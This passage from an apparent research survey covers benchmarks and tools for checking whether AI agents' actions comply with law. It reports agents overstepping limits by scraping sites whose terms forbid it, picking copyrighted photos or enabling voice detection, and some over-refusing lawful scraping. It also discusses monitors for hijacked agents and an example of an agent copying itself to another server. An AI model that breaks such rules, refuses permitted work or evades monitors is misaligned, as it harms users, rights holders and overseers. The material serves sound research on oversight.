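### Whether the source supports the claim

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes scoring whether a source *warrants* a claim, meaning that it entitles someone to make it, instead of treating hallucination mainly as a matter of invented sources. In its example, someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of yes could cite a real rule that does give 30 days, but the next part of the same rule gives 60 days if a federal agency is a party.

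Their definition has five conditions. For a claim c, a source a and a legal context k, which includes the place, the date and the facts, one can write it as

warranted(c, a, k) = exists(a) ∧ supports(a, c) ∧ applies(a, k) ∧ current(a, k) ∧ status(a, k)

The last condition holds if the source has the legal force that the answer gives it. Take the claim that the Lyon company had to inform the recipients about its use of their data. Each of the first five citations below fails a different condition:

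| Citation | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 104 | It doesn't exist |
| GDPR, Article 6 | It requires a lawful ground for using data, but contains no duty to inform anyone |
| GDPR, Article 13 | It applies only to data collected from the person |
| 1995 data protection directive, Article 11 | The GDPR repealed it in 2018 |
| The EU's official summary of the GDPR, cited as law | It explains the law but isn't binding |
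| GDPR, Article 14 | Nothing |

A lookup catches the first error. It can also catch the fourth and fifth if the collection records dates and separates laws from commentary. Catching the second and third requires a person or a program to read the article and compare it with the claim and the facts. Even a warranted citation doesn't prove that the model reasoned well, since the model can cite the right section for the wrong reason.

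Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six prompts with three answers each, which they wrote themselves. This test shows that people can apply the labels, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail. Larger tests would be expensive because Taranukhin and Shwartz want a legally trained reviewer to audit the claims in every answer. They warn that using a language model as the judge saves money but tends to reproduce the errors under study.

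Liu and colleagues measured how well language models do this sort of checking. Their test set has 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, half of them with planted errors, and 300 statements by language models about what a court decided. There are five kinds of error: the case doesn't exist, the name and reference don't match, the page number is wrong, the quotation is inaccurate, or the case doesn't support the claim.

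With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without them. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a listed error. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the inaccurate quotations, 83.2% of the unsupported claims and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Page numbers were difficult to check partly because many are available only in commercial databases.

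Much of this checking would be easier with statutes, because a program can compare a quotation with the provision's text word for word, and paragraph numbers are part of the published law. Only the unsupported claims would still need a language model or a lawyer. None of these studies included the same test on statutes, so 83.2% is at best a rough guide to how many unsupported claims about statutes a model would catch.

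A vote among several models may not help. On the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or access to the sources would help more than consensus.

### When no statute covers the act

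A similarity search returns its k best results even if the law contains nothing on the subject. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to another server its company owns, and no statute forbids this. The search will still return a list, perhaps headed by the offence of unauthorised access to a computer, and the correct response is to reject every result.

Demir used court decisions to test whether models can do this. Each question in CaseHOLD, an existing benchmark, shows a passage from an American judgment that cites an earlier case, and offers five statements of what the earlier case decided. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the true statement with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

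When no statement was right, the six ordinary language models still picked one between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Of these, Jev picked a wrong statement least often, 30% of the time. But it also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did have a correct statement, while every ordinary model did so for fewer than 8%.

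The ordinary models were mostly small and cheap and ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might well abstain more reliably. The replacement statements were also chosen to resemble the true ones, although a checker that uses similarity search faces the same difficulty. Models also answered too readily in the Korean fire safety test.

Demir cites an explanation by Kalai and colleagues, who trace the habit to the way developers train and grade models. If a correct answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model does best by always guessing. A checker's developer can use a different rule. If a wrong citation costs k times as much as having a lawyer review the case, the checker should accept a citation only when

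probability that it is right > 1 − 1/k

With k = 10, the citation needs a probability above 90%. Demir knows of no study that has measured k for legal research, so someone would have to choose its value. The rule also requires probabilities that match how often the model is right, and a decision model's probabilities can shift with the wording of the question.

A simpler safeguard is to accept an answer only when two different models agree on it. In Demir's test, requiring a decision model to agree with the best ordinary model halved that model's wrong citations. Cases where the two disagreed went to a person for review instead of being decided by majority vote.

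Applicability matching should also help, because the model doesn't have to pick a statute when none applies. If the model rejects every candidate, the checker can report that it found no applicable provision. The checker should also list the statutes it searched, because the relevant law may be missing from its collection.

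## Tests on the conduct of AI systems

Most of the tests described so far concern people, such as taxpayers, tenants and divorcing couples, but a few concern AI systems. In some of these, a language model reads a document about an AI system and judges whether the system complies with a law, which is close to what a checker does. In others, an agent gets an ordinary task that it can do lawfully or unlawfully, and researchers record what it does. These tests show how often agents break rules and how researchers detect it, but they don't measure how well a model judges compliance.

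### Judging documents about AI systems

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, before putting them on the market. By some estimates an assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do part of this work.

Companies rarely publish the documents these assessments rely on, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems. The systems covered eight uses, including exam proctoring and credit scoring. For each excerpt, the model planned how the system would comply with or breach one of five articles of the Act, then wrote the documentation a company might hand to an assessor. The articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

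Six people with legal training (students, graduates and qualified lawyers) rated the excerpts, three to each. A rating of 1 meant that compliance was very unlikely and 5 that it was very likely. To measure how far they agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (disagreement observed / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Here it was 0.651, so the raters disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. Some of the disagreement was about strictness. One rater tended to give low scores and another high ones, and leaving both out raises alpha to 0.786. The raters also disagreed about particular cases, such as one credit-scoring system's risk management, which received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. They had little to guide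 them, because no court had interpreted the Act yet and the technical standards were unfinished.

Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's rating with the median of the three human ratings. The table shows the results for six of the models, all as percentages of the 120 excerpts.

| Model | Same as the median | Higher (more lenient) | Lower (stricter) |
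|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| o3 mini | 44.2 | 54.2 | 1.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. o3 mini rated compliance higher than the experts did in more than half of the cases, so a checker built on it would tend to miss violations. Telling a lenient model to be strict isn't a good remedy. Asking GPT-4o for harsh ratings reduced its average overrating of compliance from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its ratings agreed less well with the experts' overall.

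All ten models came out between May 2024 and August 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the median expert rating is a questionable standard when the experts disagree. A model that gave the credit-scoring system a 1 would be four points off the median, even though one of the three experts also gave it a 1.

The bigger limitation for our purposes is that the benchmark doesn't test retrieval, because each model received the text of the relevant article with the excerpt. Without that text, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.775 to 0.654 (measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement). GPT-4.1 mini had also written each excerpt for a single article, so the models didn't have to pick out the legally important facts from a long record. Finally, the excerpts describe how a company designed its system.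 An excerpt may describe excellent human oversight that nobody carries out, and only a record of the system's conduct could reveal the failure.

### Systems that find the law themselves

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, report a competition held between May and August 2026 in which the systems had to find the provisions themselves. The competition had 110 questions about the AI Act. Each question had up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet, and most had a list of articles or annexes to cite. GPT-5.4 judged the answers, and a human reviewer who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them.

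Five specialised assistants took part, four from companies and one from a university lab. The organisers compared them with three general systems: GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts from the Act, GPT-5.5 with web search, and an older model with built-in search.

| System | Answers meeting every criterion | Expected references found |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved excerpts | 89.4% | 90.5% |
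| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| Older model with built-in search | 70.9% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 66.0% |

Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI had the best overall scores, which also include speed, brevity and tone. But GPT-5.5 with a very simple search was only about one question behind the best system in fully correct answers. Specialised development made more difference to citations. Pharos Labs added far fewer unnecessary references than the others, which would save a reviewer some work.

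In a second round, the organisers told each system that its answer might contain hallucinations and asked again. The overall scores of the best systems hardly changed, but the older model with built-in search improved by about five points.

Some of the common mistakes would matter in a checker. One question concerned a company that wants to use a high-risk system for a different purpose, which its lawyers say carries no risk. In 39 of 48 judgments, the answer did not say that the company need not keep logs for that use. Even Pharos Labs' assistant answered that the company must keep them for at least six months, which is a real duty but does not apply to that use. Another question described a gas contractor that licenses an AI system, adapts it and puts it into service under its own brand. The expected answer included the duties of both providers and deployers, and most answers were incomplete.

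The systems failed at least one criterion on 31% of the questions marked as hard and about 16% of the rest. The hard questions also had more criteria, and once Virgolin and colleagues adjusted for this, the link between difficulty and failure was no longer statistically significant. So the problem may have been the number of points to get right rather than the difficulty of any one of them, as with the seven conditions in the Lyon case.

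The answer key follows the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July, while the competition was still running, so a system that correctly used the latest text could have lost marks. Some questions contain facts, but the competition tests knowledge of the Act more than judgment of conduct.

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a program that comes closer to a complete checker. It scores a text for compliance with thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal instruments, split into 847 searchable pieces. On 15 texts that one person labelled, the program separated every compliant text from every non-compliant one.

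This result is less informative than it sounds. The program retrieves three pieces once, using the query "what are the key points of this document?", and gives the model the same summary of them every time, instead of searching for provisions that match the text it is scoring. The scores therefore depend mostly on the model's own knowledge of the law. The test also used only 15 texts, and a program that misjudged 18% of texts would still get all 15 right about 5% of the time.

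### An insurance agent with too many switches

In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how agents behave when nobody asks them to break the law. They gave agents six jobs at European organisations, such as processing dashcam footage for a car insurer, screening job applicants and setting prices for a dominant supermarket chain. They wrote ten requests for each job and had a language model produce nine variations of each, for a total of 600 requests.

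The insurer's agent has a tool that extracts sounds from a video, with separate settings for horns, collisions and voices. One request is for a summary of an accident, including the relevant audio events. The agent can do this without detecting voices. If it turns voice detection on, the researchers count the run as unlawful under Article 6 of the GDPR, because a voice is personal data. For each request, they listed in advance the settings that would make a run unlawful, and a program compares the agent's tool calls with that list.

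The share of lawful runs ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gap of 17.2 points (the paper's text mistakenly gives 27.4). GPT-4.1 scored 49.5%. All seven models date from 2025. Their ranking is uncertain because even the 95% confidence intervals of the best and worst overlap slightly. The study has no human baseline.

These figures probably overstate how often the agents would really have broken the law. Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR allows processing for reasons such as a contract or a legitimate interest, and that their lists ignore these reasons. An insurer that reads the other car's number plate in footage of an accident may well have such a reason, but the list for the accident summary marks this as unlawful. The instructions also told the agent to be "as comprehensive as you can" and not to ask for permission, which encouraged it to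 turn everything on. In the other direction, the researchers discarded runs in which the agent never called the tool needed for the task, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category.

The researchers also added the relevant legal provisions to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions, which made a negligible difference. The experiment can't show whether the model ignored the law or read it differently from the researchers. For the insurance job, the added text included all six lawful grounds in Article 6, so a model that read it carefully could conclude that the insurer had a legitimate interest in the data, and the list would still count its choice as a violation.

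### Scraping websites that forbid it

Supplying the rules made much more difference in *ScrapeBench*, which covers 1,895 popular websites as they stood in February 2026. Of these, 1,626 forbid scraping in their terms of service or in their robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may fetch. The other 269 don't explicitly forbid it. GPT-5.2 classified the terms of service, and a simple program classified the robots.txt files. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with at least 97.9% of the labels.

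The agent's task is to scrape a site's landing page, using a tool that fetches web addresses. If the agent fetches ordinary content from a site that forbids scraping, the run counts as a violation. The researchers tested six models available in early 2026, using eight versions of the request. When the request mentioned no rules, five of the six models almost never declined to scrape a site that forbade it, and Grok 4.20 declined 11% of the time.

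The table shows how often the agents declined to scrape the forbidden sites when given three other versions of the request. For comparison, the researchers had people decide whether to press a button that appeared to scrape a site.

| | Given links to the rules | Given the text and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
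| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| People | 57.3% | 65.1% | – |

For most models, the text mattered more than the warning. When given the text without a warning, GPT-5.2 declined 73.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 declined 83.6% of the time.

Agents that had only the links usually opened them. GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt in every run and the terms in 83%, but still scraped most of the forbidden sites. When agents explained a violation, about 70% of the time they said that robots.txt allowed scraping, and they disregarded the terms.

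The fetching tool may explain part of this. It returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page, whereas the researchers pasted in up to 100,000 characters of the terms. A ban in the middle of a long document would have reached the agent only in the pasted version. Some links also led to the wrong page, such as the link to the terms for Microsoft's website, which led to a page about recycling. A checker could fail in the same way if its search cuts off the relevant paragraph.

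An agent's refusal rate isn't enough to judge it by, because it may decline lawful tasks too. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 99.7% of the forbidden sites when told to ignore the rules, but also 98.5% of the others. With the text in the prompt and no warning, it declined 83.6% of the forbidden sites and only 8.2% of the others, so it was clearly using the rules to decide. People were worse at telling the sites apart. Even with the legal warning, they declined 65.1% of the forbidden sites and 45.8% of the others, possibly because many never opened the terms.

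Two runs by Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate a problem with fixed labels. On Microsoft's site, the model noted that it couldn't verify the terms of use but scraped the page anyway. On the site of Budget, a car rental company, it couldn't read the terms either and declined to scrape as a precaution. The researchers counted the first run as a violation and the second as an unnecessary refusal, though in both cases the most accurate answer to whether scraping was allowed would have been "unknown".

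The rules in this test are also website terms rather than statutes. Such terms are a contract at most, and whether a court would enforce them depends on the country and the purpose of the scraping. The researchers therefore don't claim that any of the runs was illegal.

### Choosing a picture for a hiking website

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asks agents to pick a picture for a hiking website, for T-shirts and caps, or for a presentation to investors. The agent chooses from 200 photographs, half of them public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service and half copyrighted pictures from a commercial library. The researchers paired the photographs so that the two halves look alike, so an agent can tell them apart reliably only by opening a file's copyright notice. Choosing a copyrighted picture counts as a violation.

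The tests covered eleven models released between May 2024 and December 2025, and 176 people who had no legal training for the task. The table gives the average violation rate over the three tasks for some of them.

| | No mention of copyright | Asked to respect copyright | Told not to worry about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
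| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 13.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0% | 24.6% | 65.7% |
| People | 36.3% | 2.2% | 47.6% |

Picking a photograph at random would produce a violation 50% of the time. Without a reminder, the best agents did only somewhat better than chance, and Llama 4 Scout did no better. In about 45 of 100 reviewed violations, the agent had never opened a copyright notice.

A reminder alone, with no legal text, cut the agents' violations by more than half. The commercial models even chose fewer copyrighted pictures when the user told them not to worry about copyright than when the user didn't mention it, perhaps because any mention of copyright prompted them to check. People did much better than the agents when asked to respect copyright, but only about 15 people were tested on each combination of task and request.

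In about a quarter of the violations that Hui and colleagues reviewed, the agent had opened the notice and chosen the picture anyway. Some of these agents had reasoned that the user must already have the rights because the picture was in the project folder. The researchers treat this reasoning as a mistake, but it might be correct in a real company, since firms buy licences for stock photographs and keep the files in shared folders. The notice identifies the copyright owner but doesn't show whether the company has paid for a licence. A checker would need the company's licence records, which the agent's trace wouldn't contain.

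### Answers settled in advance

All three tests of agents detect violations in essentially the same way:

violation = the agent did a certain act ∧ the researchers had marked that act as forbidden

A program can often score these tests in a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time, so they are a sensible way to compare agents. But the researchers settled the legal questions that a checker has to answer before any agent ran. They chose the governing rule, decided that it applied, and excluded complications such as fair use, licences and legitimate interests. The violation rate in these tests therefore does not measure how accurately a checker would judge the same runs.

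A checker will probably do better with flat prohibitions than with rules that require weighing one interest against another. Most agents complied far more often once they had the text of website terms that ban scraping, which leave little room for argument. Supplying Article 6 of the GDPR, which offers six possible justifications for processing personal data, changed almost nothing. The tests differ in many other ways, so they are only weak evidence for this.

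Developers could reuse these runs to test a checker by giving it an agent's trace from the scraping test and the site's rules, then seeing whether it tells the forbidden sites from the others. The scraping and copyright tests both include lawful options that closely resemble the unlawful ones. PROSLEX, the Indian criminal law dataset, has no such lawful options. But lawyers would first have to review the tests' labels, for the reasons given above.

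### Testing a checker from trace to verdict

None of these tests goes from a trace to a legal verdict. A test that did would need real traces, a full collection of statutes, lawful cases that resemble violations, and verdicts from several lawyers.

The traces should be raw records of agents at work, including repeated steps, irrelevant results and gaps. Companies that run agents have many such records, but many contain customers' personal data and trade secrets. Marino and colleagues invite companies to publish anonymised versions of their compliance documents, and companies might be able to publish traces in the same way. Otherwise, researchers could run agents on realistic tasks with invented customers. Each trace should come with a separate file of facts that an investigator could obtain on request, such as consent records and licences, so that the test can show whether the checker requests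 the facts it needs.

The checker should have to search dated versions of all the statutes and regulations of at least one jurisdiction, without any hint about which provision matters. The collection would then contain the distractors that a real search returns.

The lawful cases are the easiest part to design. Starting from one violation, a researcher can change a single fact at a time. With the Lyon emails, the set might look like this:

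| Change to the facts | Correct verdict on Article 14 |
|---|---|
| None | Violation |
| The email contains all the information that Article 14 requires | No violation |
| The company had already informed every recipient by letter | No violation |
| Recipients had typed their addresses into the company's own form | Article 14 doesn't apply, so check Article 13 |
| The directory contained only shared addresses for general enquiries | No duty to inform anyone |
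| Nothing in the record shows where the addresses came from | Unknown |

All six descriptions would have similar embeddings, and a checker that only detects unsolicited advertising would report a violation for all of them. Lichkovski and colleagues already vary the facts this way in one of their insurance requests, where a driver has consented to the use of her facial data and face detection is no longer on the list of unlawful settings.

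At least three lawyers should judge each trace independently and record which provisions apply, which conditions hold, which facts are missing and their verdict. The benchmark should keep all of their answers, because a median would hide disagreements like the ratings of 1, 5 and 5 for the credit-scoring system. After the first checkers have run on the benchmark, the lawyers should also review any provision that a checker cited and they had not, as researchers did with STARA's answers on unemployment law.

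This would be expensive but not prohibitively so. If a lawyer charges €200 an hour, the rate Louis and Spanakis assumed for their Belgian questions, and needs an hour per trace, then 500 traces with three lawyers each would cost

500 × 3 × €200 = €300,000.

Traces that differ in only one fact should take less time after the first. The developers would have to keep most of the set private so that future models can't memorise it, as Lichkovski and colleagues do with five of their six jobs.

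Researchers should report a score for each step as well as for the verdict. They could supply the correct provisions, as in the German exam benchmark, and could also replace the checker's description of the conduct with a lawyer's, to see how much each change improves the verdicts. They should also give the same traces to lawyers who didn't help write the answer key. If the checker disagrees with the key no more often than those lawyers do, it may already be as good as the key can measure.

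The test needs many more lawful traces than unlawful ones, because a few dozen lawful traces can't show whether a checker wrongly flags one action in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

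## What error rates mean for automated checks on agents

Almost everything an agent does is lawful, so a checker that wrongly flags one lawful action in a hundred could raise more false alarms than its users can handle. A checker that wrongly flags one in ten thousand may sound only slightly better, but it would raise a hundredth as many.

Suppose a company's agents perform one million actions, 1,000 of which break the law. The search finds the violated provision for 75% of those 1,000. The judge, the language model that gives the verdict, recognises 85% of the violations whose provision was found and wrongly flags 5% of lawful actions. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a complete checker.

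violations caught = 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 640

wrong flags = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

share of flags that are right = 640 / (640 + 49,950) ≈ 1.3%

A lawyer would have to review roughly 79 flags to find one violation. Better retrieval would hardly change this, because even if the checker caught all 1,000 violations, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

A 5% false alarm rate is not especially pessimistic. If the judge checks 100 candidate provisions for each action and wrongly finds a violation in one of every 2,000 checks, it will flag about 4.9% of lawful actions, assuming its mistakes are independent.

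### How rare violations are

*PreAct-Bench*, which tests programs that try to predict harmful behavior by agents, uses the general formula. Write π for the share of actions that are violations (the base rate), s for the share of violations the checker catches, and f for its false alarm rate. Then, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026) has it,

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table keeps s at 64% and varies the other two.

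| Violations among all actions | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 88% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 39% | 87% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% | 39% |

The share of flags that are right depends mainly on the ratio between the base rate and the false alarm rate. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, the checker can wrongly flag no more than about one lawful action in 1,570 if at least half of its flags are to be right.

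Monitors for other kinds of trouble have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that look for agents following an attacker's instructions. One of them gave an attacked run a higher score than an ordinary run 88% of the time. But if 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, and if 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% would be.

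Those figures also depend on what the harmless runs look like. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. The last step of a legal checker mostly receives harmless conduct that resembles a violation, so a false alarm rate measured on ordinary conduct would be too low.

A test set made up mostly of violations hides how often a detector's flags would be wrong when violations are rare. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the runs were failures, so 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were right. The detector caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successes. At those rates, if only 1% of runs failed, 6% of its flags would be right.

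*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Violent reoffenders were 4.3 times as likely as other defendants to get a high-risk score. In the Florida data, where 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently, 47% of the high-risk scores were right. If the base rate were 2%, only 8% of the high-risk scores would be right.

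COMPAS also raised false alarms more often for Black defendants, wrongly labelling 14.2% of them as likely to commit violence, compared with 4.9% of white defendants. A legal checker could likewise have a low average false alarm rate and still wrongly flag one group of users or one kind of business constantly, so developers should measure the rate for each group and kind of business.

### Mistakes that come together

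Multiplying 75% by 85% is correct only if the 85% was measured on cases where the search found the provision. If developers instead test the judge separately, giving it the right provision every time, multiplying the two figures means assuming that cases that are hard for the search are no harder than average for the judge.

The checker catches 750 violations if the judge succeeds whenever the search does, but only 600 if the two never fail on the same case. A confusing behavior description makes both steps more likely to fail, so their failures probably overlap, and the checker likely catches more than 640.

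Whether mistakes are independent also determines how much a second judge helps. Suppose the checker flags an action only if two judges agree, and each has a 5% false alarm rate. The number of wrong flags falls from 49,950 to about 2,500 if their mistakes are independent, but stays at 49,950 if their mistakes are identical. Models tend to share mistakes, as the Colombian law test showed, so a developer should measure the false alarm rate of the two judges together.

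Mistakes also repeat across actions. A judge that misreads one clause about newsletters will flag every newsletter the company sends. A lawyer could therefore dismiss thousands of the 49,950 wrong flags at once, but one new type of task could also suddenly double the rate of wrong flags.

### Blocking an action

Blocking actions requires the lowest error rates, because each false alarm stops lawful work. If a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking each action in a lawful 50-action task, about 92% of such tasks will be blocked at least once.

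In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) measured this trade-off for attacks on agents. Ray had 23 language models score 97 harmless tasks and 35 malicious ones, and looked for thresholds that would guarantee a low rate of missed attacks. With a target of 5%, every model's threshold blocked every task, including the harmless ones.

That result probably reflects the small sample more than the models. Ray set each threshold on half the data, which contained 17 or 18 malicious tasks, but guaranteeing a 5% miss rate under the standard formula requires at least 19. With a 10% target, one of the better models missed 1% of the malicious tasks but still blocked 78% of the harmless ones. By the same formula, guaranteeing a 1% miss rate would require at least 99 known violations, which is a lot to collect for each area of law.

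Ray also used two judges to screen a working agent's tool calls. The stricter one cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more permissive one blocked 12% of calls and made no statistically significant difference to attacks.

Blocking can also cause new problems, because a blocked agent tries something else. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without the stricter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. A company therefore has to run the agent with the checker on to measure the effect of blocking, because old traces alone aren't enough.

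### Reviewing flags, auditing and measuring trends

If the checker sends its flags to a lawyer instead, each false alarm takes up the lawyer's time. At €200 an hour and ten minutes per flag, reading all 50,590 flags would cost about €1.7 million, or €2,600 for each violation found. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the bill would be about €55,000, or €86 per violation.

Even the worse list contains violations at more than twelve times the rate of a random selection of actions. A company that can review 500 actions a month should therefore review the 500 with the highest scores. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* similarly recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. But a reviewer who has dismissed 78 flags in a row may dismiss the 79th without reading it properly.

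An audit of past actions can tolerate more mistakes, because no action is on hold while it runs. The auditor can sort flags into groups, ask for missing records and run a slower, more expensive model. Violations that the checker missed are harder to find. There are 360 of them among 949,410 unflagged actions, or about one in 2,600, so a lawyer who read 1,000 of these actions at random would probably find none.

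Measuring trends looks like the most forgiving use, because it doesn't require any single verdict to be right. One can estimate the violation rate by correcting for the checker's known errors:

violation rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the checker flags 5.06% of actions, and the formula returns the true rate of 0.1%. But if the company believes f is 4.9% when it is 5%, the formula returns 0.27%, nearly three times the true rate.

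Comparing two models has the same weakness. If a second model broke the law twice as often as the first, the checker would flag 5.12% of its actions, compared with 5.06% of the first model's. Even with a million actions from each, that difference would not quite be statistically significant. The second model might also be flagged more often because it writes longer messages, which set off more false alarms, so lawyers should check a random sample of each model's flags.

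Trends are much easier to measure on tests designed to tempt agents to break the law. If half of the runs in a test were violations, 93% of the same checker's flags would be correct. Kolt and colleagues propose that governments require periodic evaluations of whether AI systems uphold legal rules. An imperfect checker could help with those evaluations long before it was accurate enough to block an agent's actions.

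### Rules compiled in advance

A company can turn the most important rules into conditions that a program checks, so that it doesn't have to search the statutes for every action. Researchers have mostly tested this with company policies and website rules rather than statutes.

In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) built a system in which a language model copies individual rules out of a policy document, along with their definitions and scope, and rewrites each as a logical formula. The model also splits vague rules into simpler ones, merges duplicates, and groups the rules by the type of action they restrict, such as deleting data or buying a product.

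When an agent is about to act, the system looks up the rules for that type of action. It uses tools and language models to establish the facts each rule mentions, then runs code to check each rule's formula. Rules have different weights, learned from examples, so that one badly translated rule doesn't block everything.

Chen and colleagues tested it on runs from six web environments, in which they had attacked agents to make them break rules. The table gives the range over two kinds of attack.

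| Method | Verdicts that were right | False alarm rate | Violated rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt containing the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 |
| A separate prompt for each rule | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 |

The second row suggests that applicability matching could cause more false alarms. Asking about each rule separately found far more of the violated rules than one long prompt did, but it also doubled the false alarm rate.

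ShieldAgent's false alarm rate averaged 4.8%. If only one run in 1,000 broke a rule, at most about 2% of the runs it flagged would be real violations. Half a minute per check is also a long wait when the agent is in a conversation.

When the system gave agents feedback as they worked, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 45% to 64%, averaged over the six environments. More than a third of completed tasks still broke a rule.

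A small model trained to check compliance can be about as accurate as a large general model and much faster. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, created PolicyGuardBench, which has about 60,000 pairs of a rule and an agent's run. GPT-4o drafted the rules, such as "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". Their four-billion-parameter model judged 90.1% of the test pairs correctly, taking about 23 milliseconds for each. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 89.8% correctly and took more than a second for each. The Llama Guard models, which filter harmful content, mostly gave nearly every pair the same label, so a general safety filter can't replace a compliance check.

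The model's 90.1% accuracy may be close to the most this benchmark can measure, because people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with its labels only 89.8% of the time. Violations make up 42.4% of the benchmark's pairs, and the published scores imply that the model caught about 82% of them and wrongly flagged about 4% of the other pairs. If only one pair in 1,000 were a violation and those rates stayed the same, about 2% of the model's flags would be correct.

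Most of the checker's errors were missed violations, often of rules about totals, such as a spending limit that several purchases together exceed. In a live test, the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule rose only from 10.20% to 16.33%. Those percentages would match 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the test may have been very small.

### Letting code keep track of time

Ordinary code can add up purchases perfectly, so it makes sense to divide the work. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a language model only to label what happened at each step. A program then checks the sequence of labels against a formula in temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time. For the Lyon emails, one such formula might be

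always ( first_message(p) ∧ from_other_source(p) → names_source(p) )

where → means "requires". The language model would decide whether a particular email names the source. The program would apply the rule to all 4,000 recipients and, for each one, report that the rule is satisfied, broken or still open.

In three simulated environments, small language models that supplied labels to this program found violations at least as well as much larger models that judged the whole record alone. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the correct answers came from the same program with perfect labels. But a separate test also supports dividing the work this way. Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether one event in a list came after another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and the most advanced models failed in the same way on more complicated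 patterns.

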